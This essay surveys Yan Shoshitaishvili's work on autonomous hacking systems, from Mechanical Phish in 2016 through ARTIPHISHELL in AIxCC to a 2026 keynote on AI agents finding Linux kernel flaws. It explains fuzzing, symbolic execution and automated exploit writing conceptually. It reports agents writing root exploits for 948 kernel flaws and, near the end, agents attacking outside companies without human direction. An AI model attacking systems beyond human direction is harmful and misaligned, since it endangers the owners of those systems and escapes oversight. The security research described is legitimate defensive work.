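# Yan Shoshitaishvili on AI in offensive and defensive security

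## Mechanical Phish, the autonomous hacking system released in 2016

Yan Shoshitaishvili, who goes by Zardus online, is a computer security researcher and associate professor at Arizona State University. He builds programs that find flaws in other programs. His staff biography, Arizona State University's *Yan Shoshitaishvili*, credits him and his collaborators with angr, an open-source toolkit for analysing compiled programs. From 2018 through 2021 he helped run the hacking contest at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. He also started the training platform pwn.college and has advised CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Earlier, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, he captained Shellphish, a hacking team that grew out of the university's security lab, while it built Mechanical Phish, an autonomous hacking system that contained no language model.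 His views from those years on autonomous hacking survive mostly in texts he wrote with a dozen teammates.

A few terms recur throughout his work. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability or blocks its use. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players break into prepared programs to obtain secret strings, called flags. In some of these contests, every team receives the same programs and must protect its own copies while attacking the other teams' copies. A cyber reasoning system finds vulnerabilities, proves that they are real and patches them, all without human help.

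### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge on a stage in Las Vegas, where seven cyber reasoning systems hacked one another for a day without human input. The team's account, *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Phrack, 2017), describes the rules. The final ran for 95 rounds of at least five minutes and used 82 challenges, each made of one or more compiled programs. In every round a system could submit patches for its own copies of the programs and exploits against its six rivals. The organisers ran the exploits, which succeeded if they took control of where the program would execute next or read four bytes from a secret region of memory. Rivals could download every patched program and look for vulnerabilities in it.

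A system's score for one challenge in one round was the product of three numbers. Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch slowed or broke the program. Security was 2 if no rival had exploited the program in that round and 1 otherwise. The third number rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the system was successfully attacking. A system scored zero on a challenge for one full round when it deployed a patch. If it had no successful attacks of its own, it scored 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points a round for an intact program that nobody exploited, and 100 for an exploited one. Patching therefore lost 200 points at once and saved 100 a round afterwards, so it raised the total score only if it stopped more than two rounds of successful attack.

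DARPA also simplified the operating system. The programs ran on DECREE, which was made for the contest and offers programs just seven services. Linux offers more than 300, and an analysis tool needs a model of each one (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018, *Mechanical Phish*). Many on the team thought DECREE was "the biggest thing that made the CGC possible".

### Finding crashes and turning them into exploits

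Mechanical Phish began with fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Its fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), keeps any input that reaches new code and mutates it further. The method is fast and handles fairly large programs, but it is bad at guessing exact values.

A hypothetical program reads a four-byte number, adds 7 and quits unless the sum is 2,000,000,000. If the sum matches, the program reads a name and copies it into a 32-byte buffer without checking the length. Only one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible four-byte values passes the check. A fuzzer making a thousand random guesses a second would need about 50 days on average to find it. Wrong guesses don't help the fuzzer get closer, because they all send the program down the same path.

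Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that reach a chosen part of the code. Here the tool carries an unknown *k* through the program to the comparison, which it can pass only if *k* + 7 = 2,000,000,000. A solver finds that *k* is 1,999,999,993. The fuzzer then resumes with that number and mutates the name. It soon tries a name that is too long, and the program crashes.

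Symbolic execution is too slow to use for everything, because each two-way branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths to follow, and thirty such branches in a row can give more than a billion paths. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016), a paper that Shoshitaishvili co-wrote, describes a tool that uses symbolic execution only when the fuzzer stalls. The tool, also called Driller, replays an input that the fuzzer has already found, with every byte fixed at its known value, so that there is only one path to follow. At a branch whose other side no input has yet reached, it briefly lets the bytes vary and solves for an input that goes the other way.

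They tested it on 126 programs from the contest's qualifying round, with up to 24 hours for each. Fuzzing alone crashed 68 of them and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Driller crashed 77, including six that neither method had managed by itself. That equalled the top-scoring team in the real qualifying round, though Stephens and colleagues concede that the team had worked against a deadline and they had not. (Shellphish's own entry in that round, put together in two and a half weeks, had crashed 42.)

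The fuzzer clearly contributed more than symbolic execution, which produced a useful new input for only 13 of the 41 programs where the fuzzer got stuck. But symbolic execution helped a great deal with those 13. The fuzzer had found about 28% of their eventually observed steps between blocks of code before it first stalled. Symbolic execution added 15%, and the fuzzer found the remaining 57% after the new inputs got it unstuck.

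Turning a crash into an exploit takes further work. Suppose that in the made-up program the four bytes just after the 32-byte space hold the return address, which tells the program where to continue when it has finished with the name. An overlong name would overwrite that address. Rex, the main exploit-writing tool in Mechanical Phish, would replay the crashing input symbolically and find that bytes 33 to 36 of the name determine where the program goes next. It would then use the solver to find a name that begins with the attacker's code and ends with the address of that code. Rex had a list of techniques to try for each type of crash and did not need to establish why the program had crashed. A cruder and faster tool changed one byte at a time to see what each byte controlled, and a third looked for programs that leaked secret data without crashing.

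### Patching, and deciding what to deploy

The patching component, Patcherex, hardened every program in general ways because the team ran short of people to develop the patches it had planned for particular flaws. One technique scrambles each return address with a random number and unscrambles it just before use. If an attacker overwrites the address without knowing the number, the program jumps to a useless location and crashes without giving the attacker control. Patcherex also added traps for rivals who might study the patched programs. One trap froze QEMU, a common emulator. The organisers' live display also depended on QEMU, so the trap froze the display during the public event.

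The last stage, deciding what to deploy and when, went badly. The team expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the challenges, the share that systems had crashed in the qualifying round. A few hours before the start, it decided to patch everything as soon as possible. The seven systems together exploited only 20 of the 82 challenges, so most patches lost the team a round of points without blocking an exploit. The team estimated that it lost around 17,000 points this way, more than the gap between it and first place.

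| System | Points | Challenges exploited | Flags captured | Challenges lost to rivals | Flags lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (1st) | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 16 | 160 |
| Xandra (2nd) | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 14 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish (3rd) | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 12 | 68 |

According to figures in Phrack, Mechanical Phish ranked first of the seven systems in attack, both by flags captured and by the number of challenges on which it captured them. In defence it lost flags on the fewest challenges and lost the second-fewest flags, behind Xandra. It finished third overall and won $750,000. The team recalculated the final under other strategies. Mechanical Phish would have won with 271,506 points if it had patched only after launching its own exploits, and would have come second if it had never patched. A system that connected and did nothing would have scored 255,678, slightly more than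 Mechanical Phish did. Mayhem won even though it was offline for most of the second half. These results depend heavily on DARPA's scoring formula, so they are weak evidence about whether automation favours attackers or defenders in real networks, where patching carries no fixed penalty.

### What it could not do, and where people came in

Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs and wrote exploits for 15. Part of the shortfall came from ordinary bugs, including a stray line of code that disabled exploitation for every challenge that consisted of several programs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also described a deeper limit in 2018. A human writing an exploit often prepares the program's memory several steps before triggering the flaw. Mechanical Phish could not go back from a crash and do this, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to find a crash with everything already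 in place.

Mechanical Phish could do much less outside the contest. It could handle Linux programs only if they kept to a few system services, and its method of rewriting programs was not guaranteed to be safe on large ones. In Phrack, the team called it "a glorified research prototype". The 2018 article compares the finalists to the first self-driving cars, which DARPA had raced in a desert but which would have done poorly in a city.

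The DEF CON contest for human teams followed directly and used the same format that year. Shellphish had qualified for both contests, so it let Mechanical Phish play alongside its human players. The system recorded what the players typed into a program while they looked for flaws and used those inputs as starting points for its own fuzzing. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish building on human input, according to the 2018 article, which does not give the count.

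In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) extended Mechanical Phish so that it could get help from people when it got stuck. (HaCRS stands for human-assisted cyber reasoning system.) The system sent people small, self-contained tasks, in which they tried to trigger new behavior in a program by using it. Helpers could see earlier sessions, input suggestions, and a list of messages that the program could print but had not yet printed. Most helpers in the experiment were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who needed no knowledge of computing. Five computer science undergraduates also took part.

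The test covered 85 contest programs that a person could operate by typing text. Fuzzing alone crashed 28 of them, and fuzzing with Driller crashed 36. Adding human help to both raised the number to 56. The Mechanical Turk workers on their own crashed none, and adding the students brought that to one. People supplied inputs that made sense, and the fuzzer then altered them in ways that caused crashes. One program was a pizza-ordering menu, where a customer has to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. The automated tools reached 19% of its code, and the helpers reached 52%.

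The help cost only about $2,000 for just over 300 workers across all the experiments. The slides for the conference talk by Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues list the same crash counts but only 183 non-experts and $1,100. The gain may not carry over to other software, because the researchers left out programs that people could not easily operate, and the helpers had short descriptions of what each program was for. The researchers also measured crashes and did not try to count working exploits.

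As far as co-authored texts can show, Shoshitaishvili thought in 2017 and 2018 that full autonomy worked but found less. The HaCRS paper keeps the machine in charge of deciding what to do next and judging the results, because only then can the analysis cover very large amounts of software. People help with one step, and they need not be hackers. The machines lacked a sense of what a program is for, and the paper describes human intuition as something that "has not yet been replicated", where "yet" leaves room for a change of mind. In later, undated slides, *A Look at Resilience Breakdowns of Human assisted Cyber Reasoning Systems*, he still wrote that the obstacles that stop automated analysis "are not a solved problem".

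### Publishing the code

Shellphish released Mechanical Phish within weeks of the final and said in January 2017 that it was the only finalist to have released its system. On its page about the contest, *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, the team promises "every last line of code" for others to use, learn from and build on. The Phrack article adds that the team was indebted to others' work, since Mechanical Phish relied on a long list of free software, including AFL, which every finalist had used. The team also hoped the work would outlive the contest, and thought a published system would make it easier for newcomers to enter a second contest if the community ever organised one.

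The released system was hard to use. Help Net Security's *Open sourced*, a news report from August 2016, called the material "both incomplete and jumbled". The team itself warned of "rough components, missing documentation, and ghosts in the machine", said that installation might be very difficult, and expected to work on the code only when academic duties allowed. The system had about 100,000 lines of code, some 70,000 of them in angr, spread across more than 30 repositories.

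It is unclear whether others benefited from the release of Mechanical Phish. The HaCRS experiment depended on the released code, but largely the same people ran it. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017), an outside review, covered Mechanical Phish, but it also covered Mayhem, whose makers had not published their system, so coverage did not depend on publication. The best evidence of benefit is angr, which according to Shoshitaishvili's university biography has supported hundreds of research papers and helped to find thousands of bugs. But the team had released angr shortly after the qualifying round, well before the final. Its success is a good argument for publishing analysis tools, but it does not show that anyone needed the exploit writer too.

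The exploit writer, Rex, is the troubling part, because Shellphish released it as a tool that anyone could run separately from the rest, and a program that turns crashes into exploits works just as well for a criminal as for a tester. People in security have argued about such releases for years. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a blog post, argues that freely available attack tools serve a vital purpose. It responds to a critic who wanted to stop their open publication, through voluntary restraint or regulation, because it makes bad actors more capable. Real cases support the critic's worry. The Record, a security news outlet, reports that Kuba Gretzky published Evilginx, his tool for intercepting the extra login step meant to protect accounts, in 2017 to push companies into better defences. Attackers were downloading it within weeks.

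Shellphish did not answer this objection in Phrack, and the 2018 article does not mention it. A possible reply is that Evilginx worked against real accounts, whereas Mechanical Phish was built for an operating system that nobody uses outside the contest. An attacker skilled enough to adapt it to ordinary software could probably have written much of it, while a small company or volunteer project could not have, so the release plausibly helped these smaller defenders more than attackers. The released code also included the patching tools. This defence seems good enough for 2016, but it depends on the system being hard to use and gets weaker with every improvement that the team invited others to make. Shellphish's own reasons for the release, sharing and scientific progress, apply equally to a system that works well, and the team also published its 2025 successor.

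## ARTIPHISHELL and the AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

ARTIPHISHELL, Shellphish's successor to Mechanical Phish, competed in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). DARPA ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. As in 2016, the entrants were cyber reasoning systems, but they now used large language models and examined real software.

### Real software and new rules

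The contest used open-source projects in C and Java, ranging from an image library of 16,000 lines to Wireshark, a network analyser of 4.9 million lines. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the contest, explains that the organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on old flaws but making them new so that the language models could not have seen them in training. The organisers also supplied build tools for each project and, for every scored project, a harness, a small program that feeds inputs into the code under test. The systems therefore skipped some of the work that a person faces with unfamiliar software.

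A system earned up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that shows a flaw is real, for example by crashing the program. It did not have to write a working exploit. A patch earned up to 6 points. Judging whether an automated bug report was correct earned up to 1 point, and linking findings that concerned the same flaw earned up to 7, though a system lost points for a wrong link. The value of proofs, patches and judgements fell steadily to half at the deadline. In a 12-hour task, a proof submitted after one hour earned 1.92 points and a patch submitted after three hours earned 5.25. Linking the two added half their sum, 3.58.

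The organisers multiplied the score for each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* was the share of accurate submissions, so a system with half its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its score. They also tested each patch against every team's proofs, so a patch that stopped one crashing input could still fail on a rival's.

AIxCC awarded more points for patches than for proofs of vulnerability, whereas every patch in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge had carried a fixed penalty. AIxCC was a contest in defence, in which the systems did not attack one another, so its scores can't show whether automation helps attackers more than defenders.

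### How ARTIPHISHELL worked

Zhang and colleagues counted 53 components in ARTIPHISHELL and judged that it used the broadest range of techniques in the final. UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025) reports that the system has more than sixty AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps by using tools and reading their results.

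Fuzzing still did much of the searching. ARTIPHISHELL ran AFL++, a successor to the fuzzer in Mechanical Phish, starting from sample inputs the team had collected before the contest. Language models helped the fuzzers get past obstacles. One component, Grammar Guy, had a model write a grammar (a set of rules for well-formed inputs) and revise it based on which code the fuzzer had not reached. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a rival team's preview of the finalists, called it "a considerable leap forward".

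Suppose a program accepts only orders written as a name, a colon, a number and a semicolon. Random changes nearly always break that format, and the program rejects the input. Given a written rule for the format, the fuzzer can produce thousands of valid orders, including one with a name long enough to overflow the program's memory. Models also wrote Python scripts that generated useful inputs, and they annotated programs so the fuzzer could detect progress it would otherwise miss. No other finalist made such annotations.

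Mechanical Phish used symbolic execution to help its fuzzer when it got stuck, and the HaCRS experiment used people. Among the AI Cyber Challenge finalists, Zhang and colleagues list symbolic execution as a fuzzing aid only for the winner. For the same purpose, ARTIPHISHELL used language models, which could supply some of the understanding of a program's purpose that Shoshitaishvili and his co-authors had found missing in 2017.

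A second search started from the source code. Language models and two static analysers, which examine code without running it, flagged suspicious code, and a weighted vote ranked the results. Agents then tried to reach that code and make it fail, using a debugger to check their progress. The fuzzers used the agents' failed attempts as starting inputs, and the agents received the fuzzers' results.

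ARTIPHISHELL used conventional code to remove duplicate crashes. It used both an agent and a statistical comparison of crashes to look for the cause. It then had two ways of writing a patch. In one, agents explored the code freely. In the other, program analysis selected the relevant code and a language model wrote a small fix in a single attempt.

In documentation indexed by Ecosyste.ms (2025), Shellphish describes PatcherY, one of its patchers, as the next generation of Patcherex, the patching tool from 2016. In a sample run from June 2024, PatcherY received a crash in the Linux kernel's code for handling encryption keys, and the model took 17 seconds to propose a check on the key's length. The check was meant to fix one particular mistake, unlike Patcherex's general hardening.

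To check each patch, ARTIPHISHELL rebuilt the program, replayed up to 20 crashing inputs, ran the project's own tests, had a language model criticise the fix and fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. It then waited at least an hour before submitting, so that it could choose a small set of patches covering every crash it knew about. The ACTION AI Institute, directed by Shellphish adviser Giovanni Vigna, called the resulting fixes "mathematically sound". That is too strong, because a wrong patch can pass all of these checks.

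### Fifth place

In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15, according to the award slides by DARPA's programme manager, Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. ARTIPHISHELL was the only system to patch a particular flaw in the web server nginx (Purdue University, 2024). Shellphish was one of seven teams out of 42 to reach the final, and each finalist received $2 million.

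The final ran for about 143 hours, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). (DARPA first gave the total as 70, so some accounts have lower percentages.) DARPA also counted 18 real, previously unknown flaws and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. At least ten of the 15 real Java flaws on their list made a program run out of memory or stack space, which can crash a service but rarely lets an attacker take it over.

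DARPA's often-repeated figure of $152 is the average cost per successful submission, not the cost of finding and fixing a vulnerability. A successful submission could be just a proof that a vulnerability exists or a judgement on a bug report.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures for each team. Patch counts exclude duplicates, and the last column shows how much each team used of its $50,000 in language-model credits.

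| Team | Points | Patches counted | Accurate | Spent on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | $600 |

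Shellphish fell behind mostly in patching. Shellphish and Trail of Bits each had 31 counted proofs of vulnerability and the same accuracy of 90.3%, but Trail of Bits produced 19 accurate patches to Shellphish's 11. Shellphish's perfect record on patches earned it an award but hardly any points, because the penalty for errors was so small. That record would matter much more to a project maintainer than it did in the scoring, although 11 patches are too few to show that the checks always work. Zhang and colleagues attribute the record to the strict filtering and to the particular challenges that the system happened to patch.

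Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the final. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring through all seven phases, while the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring after the third and fourth. Theori would have come second without its penalties. Lacrosse's system produced over 1,200 proofs for a single flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues say that Shellphish over-engineered ARTIPHISHELL at the expense of reliability, so it missed flaws that basic techniques could handle. Several of the researchers come from rival finalists, including Team Atlanta, but the teams reviewed the relevant parts of the study before submission.

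The researchers also tried simple tools on the same flaws. Ordinary parallel fuzzing found 34 of the 63, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, patched 33 when given a crashing input for each. They conclude that a system reliably applying such basic techniques would have placed in the top three. This is a best-case estimate, because the fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to reach a flaw and neither tool had to handle dozens of tasks at once.

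But the finalists together found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed. The researchers attribute this mainly to language models, which could work out file formats and undo encodings. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system was told which recent change to examine. All the systems missed the same two flaws in curl, a data-transfer tool, where the input had to pass through encryption or bit-level arithmetic. By the end of 2025, machines could find and fix many flaws in prepared projects without human help, but engineering failures made them miss many others that were within reach.

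### Humans alongside AI

In September 2024, shortly after the semifinal, Shoshitaishvili called ARTIPHISHELL "a giant leap toward achieving our vision of humans working alongside AI" in ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024). He added that the hardest security problems would require "new paradigms of collaboration between the human and digital world".

The contest allowed no such collaboration. Teams could not touch their systems during the final, and Trail of Bits (2025), which took second place, noted that the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. His statement makes sense if he meant that people would work outside an autonomous system, choosing what it examines and reviewing its patches. In HaCRS, people had instead helped inside the system by supplying inputs. But he did not say who would do what, and a quotation in a university's prize announcement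 is weak evidence of what he meant.

His colleague Adam Doupé was more concrete in the same article. He said that consultants audit a company's software and move on, and nobody tests it the following week. On this view, machines fill the gaps between human audits. This is Doupé's argument, though Shoshitaishvili may well agree with it.

The strongest evidence for keeping people involved came later, from Zhang and colleagues' test of Claude Code. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed the program's behavior. The finalists' systems mostly had lower error rates, but a maintainer would still want to read their patches before accepting them.

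Shoshitaishvili's published remarks around the final add little. In July 2025 he co-hosted an episode of the hacking podcast CTF Radiooo, *Shellphish's final AIxCC Submission with clasm and honululu* (2025), in which two teammates explained the system. The show notes list the role of AI in security among the topics but attribute no opinion to him. ASU News' *Teaching the world to hack (for good)* reports the fifth-place finish but quotes him only on a training event for beginners. It was Vigna who emphasized autonomy, speaking of "truly intelligent, autonomous security agents" in the ACTION AI Institute's account.

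### The published systems

Shellphish chose to publish Mechanical Phish, but it had less choice with ARTIPHISHELL. Kathleen Fisher, who directed DARPA's information technology office, said in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that all the teams, "to get their money, have to open source their technology". The release is therefore poor evidence of what Shoshitaishvili or his team thought about publication in 2025. Shellphish was one of four teams whose code was available on the day of the results. The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven systems.

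More than half a year after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined all seven published codebases and judged the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Most of the trouble came from the contest's cloud platform, which no longer existed. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines there. Each team had also built its own supporting services, and it was hard to combine a good fuzzer from one system with a good patcher from another.

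"Largely" matters here because Trail of Bits had released a version of its system for a typical laptop (*Buttercup is now open source*, 2025), and Shellphish had added a guide to running ARTIPHISHELL locally. Still, ARTIPHISHELL has 53 separately built software packages, far more than any other finalist, so a volunteer would be unlikely to set it up in an evening.

Chin and colleagues built a common framework, OSS-CRS, and moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding systems into it. They left out symbolic execution, which had produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's contest results. The ported system ran on a single 32-core machine for up to 24 hours per project, with up to $50 of language-model use for each. It found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them high-severity. When the researchers wrote, maintainers had fixed three bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded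 to the other six.

The port took roughly eight working days, which is encouraging for defenders, but the people who did it came from the team that had built Atlantis and knew how it worked. They had not yet ported ARTIPHISHELL or any other finalist's system, and they reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to maintainers.

The hope that anyone could download these systems and start fixing software was premature. The fear that criminals could download and use them was probably premature too, since criminals also lacked the cloud platform the systems needed. But overcoming that obstacle took only about eight days of expert work, and OSS-CRS is public, so the next user can skip most of that work. General-purpose AI agents, which improved greatly in 2026, don't need the contest systems.

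Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious developers could learn from the designs. They answer that the systems also repair the flaws they find, so defenders can act before attackers exploit them. This argument is stronger for the AIxCC systems than for Mechanical Phish, because they stop at a proof of vulnerability and patch much better. But an attacker can turn a proof into an exploit and ignore the patch, while a defender gains nothing until a maintainer accepts the patch and users install the update. Six out of ten reports went unanswered, which suggests that maintainers' time may limit the benefit more than access to the code does.

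Members of Shellphish have also founded a company, named Artiphishell after the system, to turn the research into a product for businesses. Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder* reports $1.5 million in funding for the company.

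## The 2026 Black Hat keynote on vulnerability research with AI agents

On 6 August 2026, a year after ARTIPHISHELL finished fifth, Shoshitaishvili gave a keynote called "Vulnerability Research in the Agentic Age" at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. He described work with undergraduates at Arizona State University, who had used language models to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The main public sources on the talk are three short recaps by people in the security industry, which cover his results better than his reasoning. He had previewed the talk in an interview with Dave Bittner of the CyberWire, a security podcast. The episode's description (thenote.app, *Black Hat preview*) lists the future of human expertise among the topics but does not say what he thinks about it.

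### A thousand flaws in the Linux kernel

The fullest recap is WeLiveSecurity's *Will vulnerability discovery decline in the AI era?*, by Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET. The team took its benchmark from a June Washington Post article, which reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. The team found about 300 with OpenAI's older GPT models. It attributed the difference to the workflows used with Mythos, so it built similar ones for three GPT models and found about 600. It then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities and found about 1,000.

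A workflow here is a series of steps that determines what the agents examine and what happens to each result. The recap does not list the team's steps, but a made-up example shows why they could help. One agent lists every place where the kernel accepts a length from an ordinary program. A second searches each place for a path on which the kernel never checks the length. A third tries to trigger each suspected flaw and drops the report if it can't. An agent told only to search the kernel would face tens of millions of lines of code and might spend its effort on a few familiar files.

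Past vulnerabilities narrow the search further. For example, if a driver was vulnerable because it checked a length and then read it again after an attacker could have changed it, agents can look for the same double read in every other driver.

The rise from 300 to 1,000 suggests that the method used with a model can matter as much as the model, but this was not a clean experiment. "Trained" might mean changing the models or just adding examples to their instructions. WeLiveSecurity gives no costs or running times, and a longer search would probably have found more flaws anyway. It also does not report how many of the 1,000 the kernel's maintainers confirmed.

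OpenAI published a similar count three months later. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an autonomous pipeline that validated 948 kernel flaws in one run and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the agents wrote working exploits for all 948, at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Ten years earlier, Mechanical Phish had written exploits for 15 small programs on a simplified operating system.

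The two totals are similar but not directly comparable, since the team's 1,000 may include flaws that only crash the machine. OpenAI's result is better evidence of what agents can do. Shoshitaishvili's team was a professor and undergraduates who started with older models, so its result says more about who can use agents.

### What people still did

In *Major Themes at Black Hat 2026*, Calpouzos (2026) cites the keynote as the prime example of a pattern across several talks. The speakers with significant findings had all steered their agents through a handmade workflow that copied how they would have done the job themselves, rather than just pointing an agent at some software and telling it to find vulnerabilities. Calpouzos calls this a force multiplier because it let them examine far more code than they could have read.

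Nearly all the speakers also got many nonsensical false alarms at first and had to adjust their workflows. One had to feed his agent fake data to get it to move on from a false finding. Calpouzos describes the talks together, so it is unclear how bad this problem was for Shoshitaishvili's team.

In April 2026, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek predicted that a great deal of important research, maybe most of it, would consist of simply pointing an agent at source code and typing "find me zero days" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*). A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The team's results are evidence against this prediction for older models, because adding workflows doubled the number of flaws found. They are weaker evidence about newer models, which may be able to plan such steps for themselves. Still, OpenAI evidently thought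 this kind of structure worth building even with a stronger model. Its pipeline has separate scout and analyst agents, followed by stages for validation, exploitability and patching.

A handmade system can also be autonomous. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026) rates autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a person still prepares each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. At level 4, the agent finishes the task alone on a target it is given, and at level 5 it also chooses its targets. A system reaches a level only if most of its results are correct. The workflow counts as part of the system, and having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level.

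On this scale, agents had reached level 4 for finding, confirming and patching real vulnerabilities by October 2025. Independent firms later confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected partners. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached level 5 when they attacked outside companies without human direction, using flaws they had discovered themselves. Lbath and colleagues used AI agents to sift more than 50,000 sources, and two of the researchers reviewed all 128 results in their final map. The evidence is better for finding flaws than for checking patches, and most of the evidence on patches comes from the systems' developers.

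The human role has changed across Shoshitaishvili's own experiments. In HaCRS, mostly untrained people supplied inputs during the analysis. In 2026, people designed the search beforehand and wrote up the findings afterwards, which takes far more knowledge. None of the recaps covers how long he expects experts to keep this role, and by November OpenAI's pipeline was already drafting its own patches.

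### More flaws than anyone can report

According to WeLiveSecurity, the team soon found flaws faster than it could report them with detailed research and a proposed fix. The backlog raised doubts about the usual responsible disclosure process, in which a finder tells the maintainer privately and allows time, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before publishing the details. The team thought this process was already broken because disclosure often increases the risk.

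A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old code with the new, write an exploit and use it on anyone who has not updated. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Mythos Preview started from public patches and wrote browser exploits within hours. They also cite a 2019 finding that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of company machines.

The waiting period assumes that nobody else will find the same flaw before it ends. That assumption was reasonable when, by one estimate from 2017, others rediscovered only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

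The team's complaint about reporting also fits what has happened to other people's reports. The table gives figures from Lbath and colleagues for reports sent to outside maintainers. Project Zero and Big Sleep, both Google programs, send a small number of carefully prepared reports, while the others send them in bulk.

| Program | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
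| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The programs differ in their targets and the severity of the flaws, and maintainers have had less time to address the newest reports. Low fix rates also predate language models. Between 2019 and 2023, maintainers fixed only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days. But the gap is wide enough that the team's care over each report looks sensible, even though it slowed them down.

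Maintainers are getting more vulnerabilities to deal with. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the kernel went from around 500 vulnerabilities per release to nearly 2,000 in version 7.2, which is overwhelming its developers. Another autonomous system confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, according to Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026).

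Yet disclosure has not become slower overall. Lbath and colleagues calculated the median time from report to fix for a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to vendors. It has been between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that covers only 28 fixed flaws. These figures are some evidence against a collapse, but limited evidence, because they exclude flaws that vendors haven't fixed. The median can stay flat while unfixed reports pile up.

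### Rewriting old libraries in Rust

Shoshitaishvili also described attempts to rewrite critical C and C++ libraries in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, gives the result: "The bugs did not disappear." The recap does not name the libraries, count the bugs, or specify whether people or agents did the rewriting. It also does not specify whether the bugs were old ones that survived or new ones. These details could greatly change what the result means.

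C lets a program write past the end of a buffer, as in the earlier example of the overlong name, or keep using memory it has already released. Ordinary Rust code checks the length and stops the program before it can write past the end. The Rust compiler also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. An attacker can then at most crash the program, which can still be a vulnerability if other people depend on it.

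This has happened in the kernel, which now contains some Rust. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, reported that the first official vulnerability in its Rust code only caused a crash (gregkh, 2025). The C code received 159 vulnerability records the same day, though the kernel has far more C than Rust. In Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*, he explains that Rust can also catch some mistakes in locking and error handling before the program runs. One of his examples is C code where the programmers forgot to release a lock after an error.

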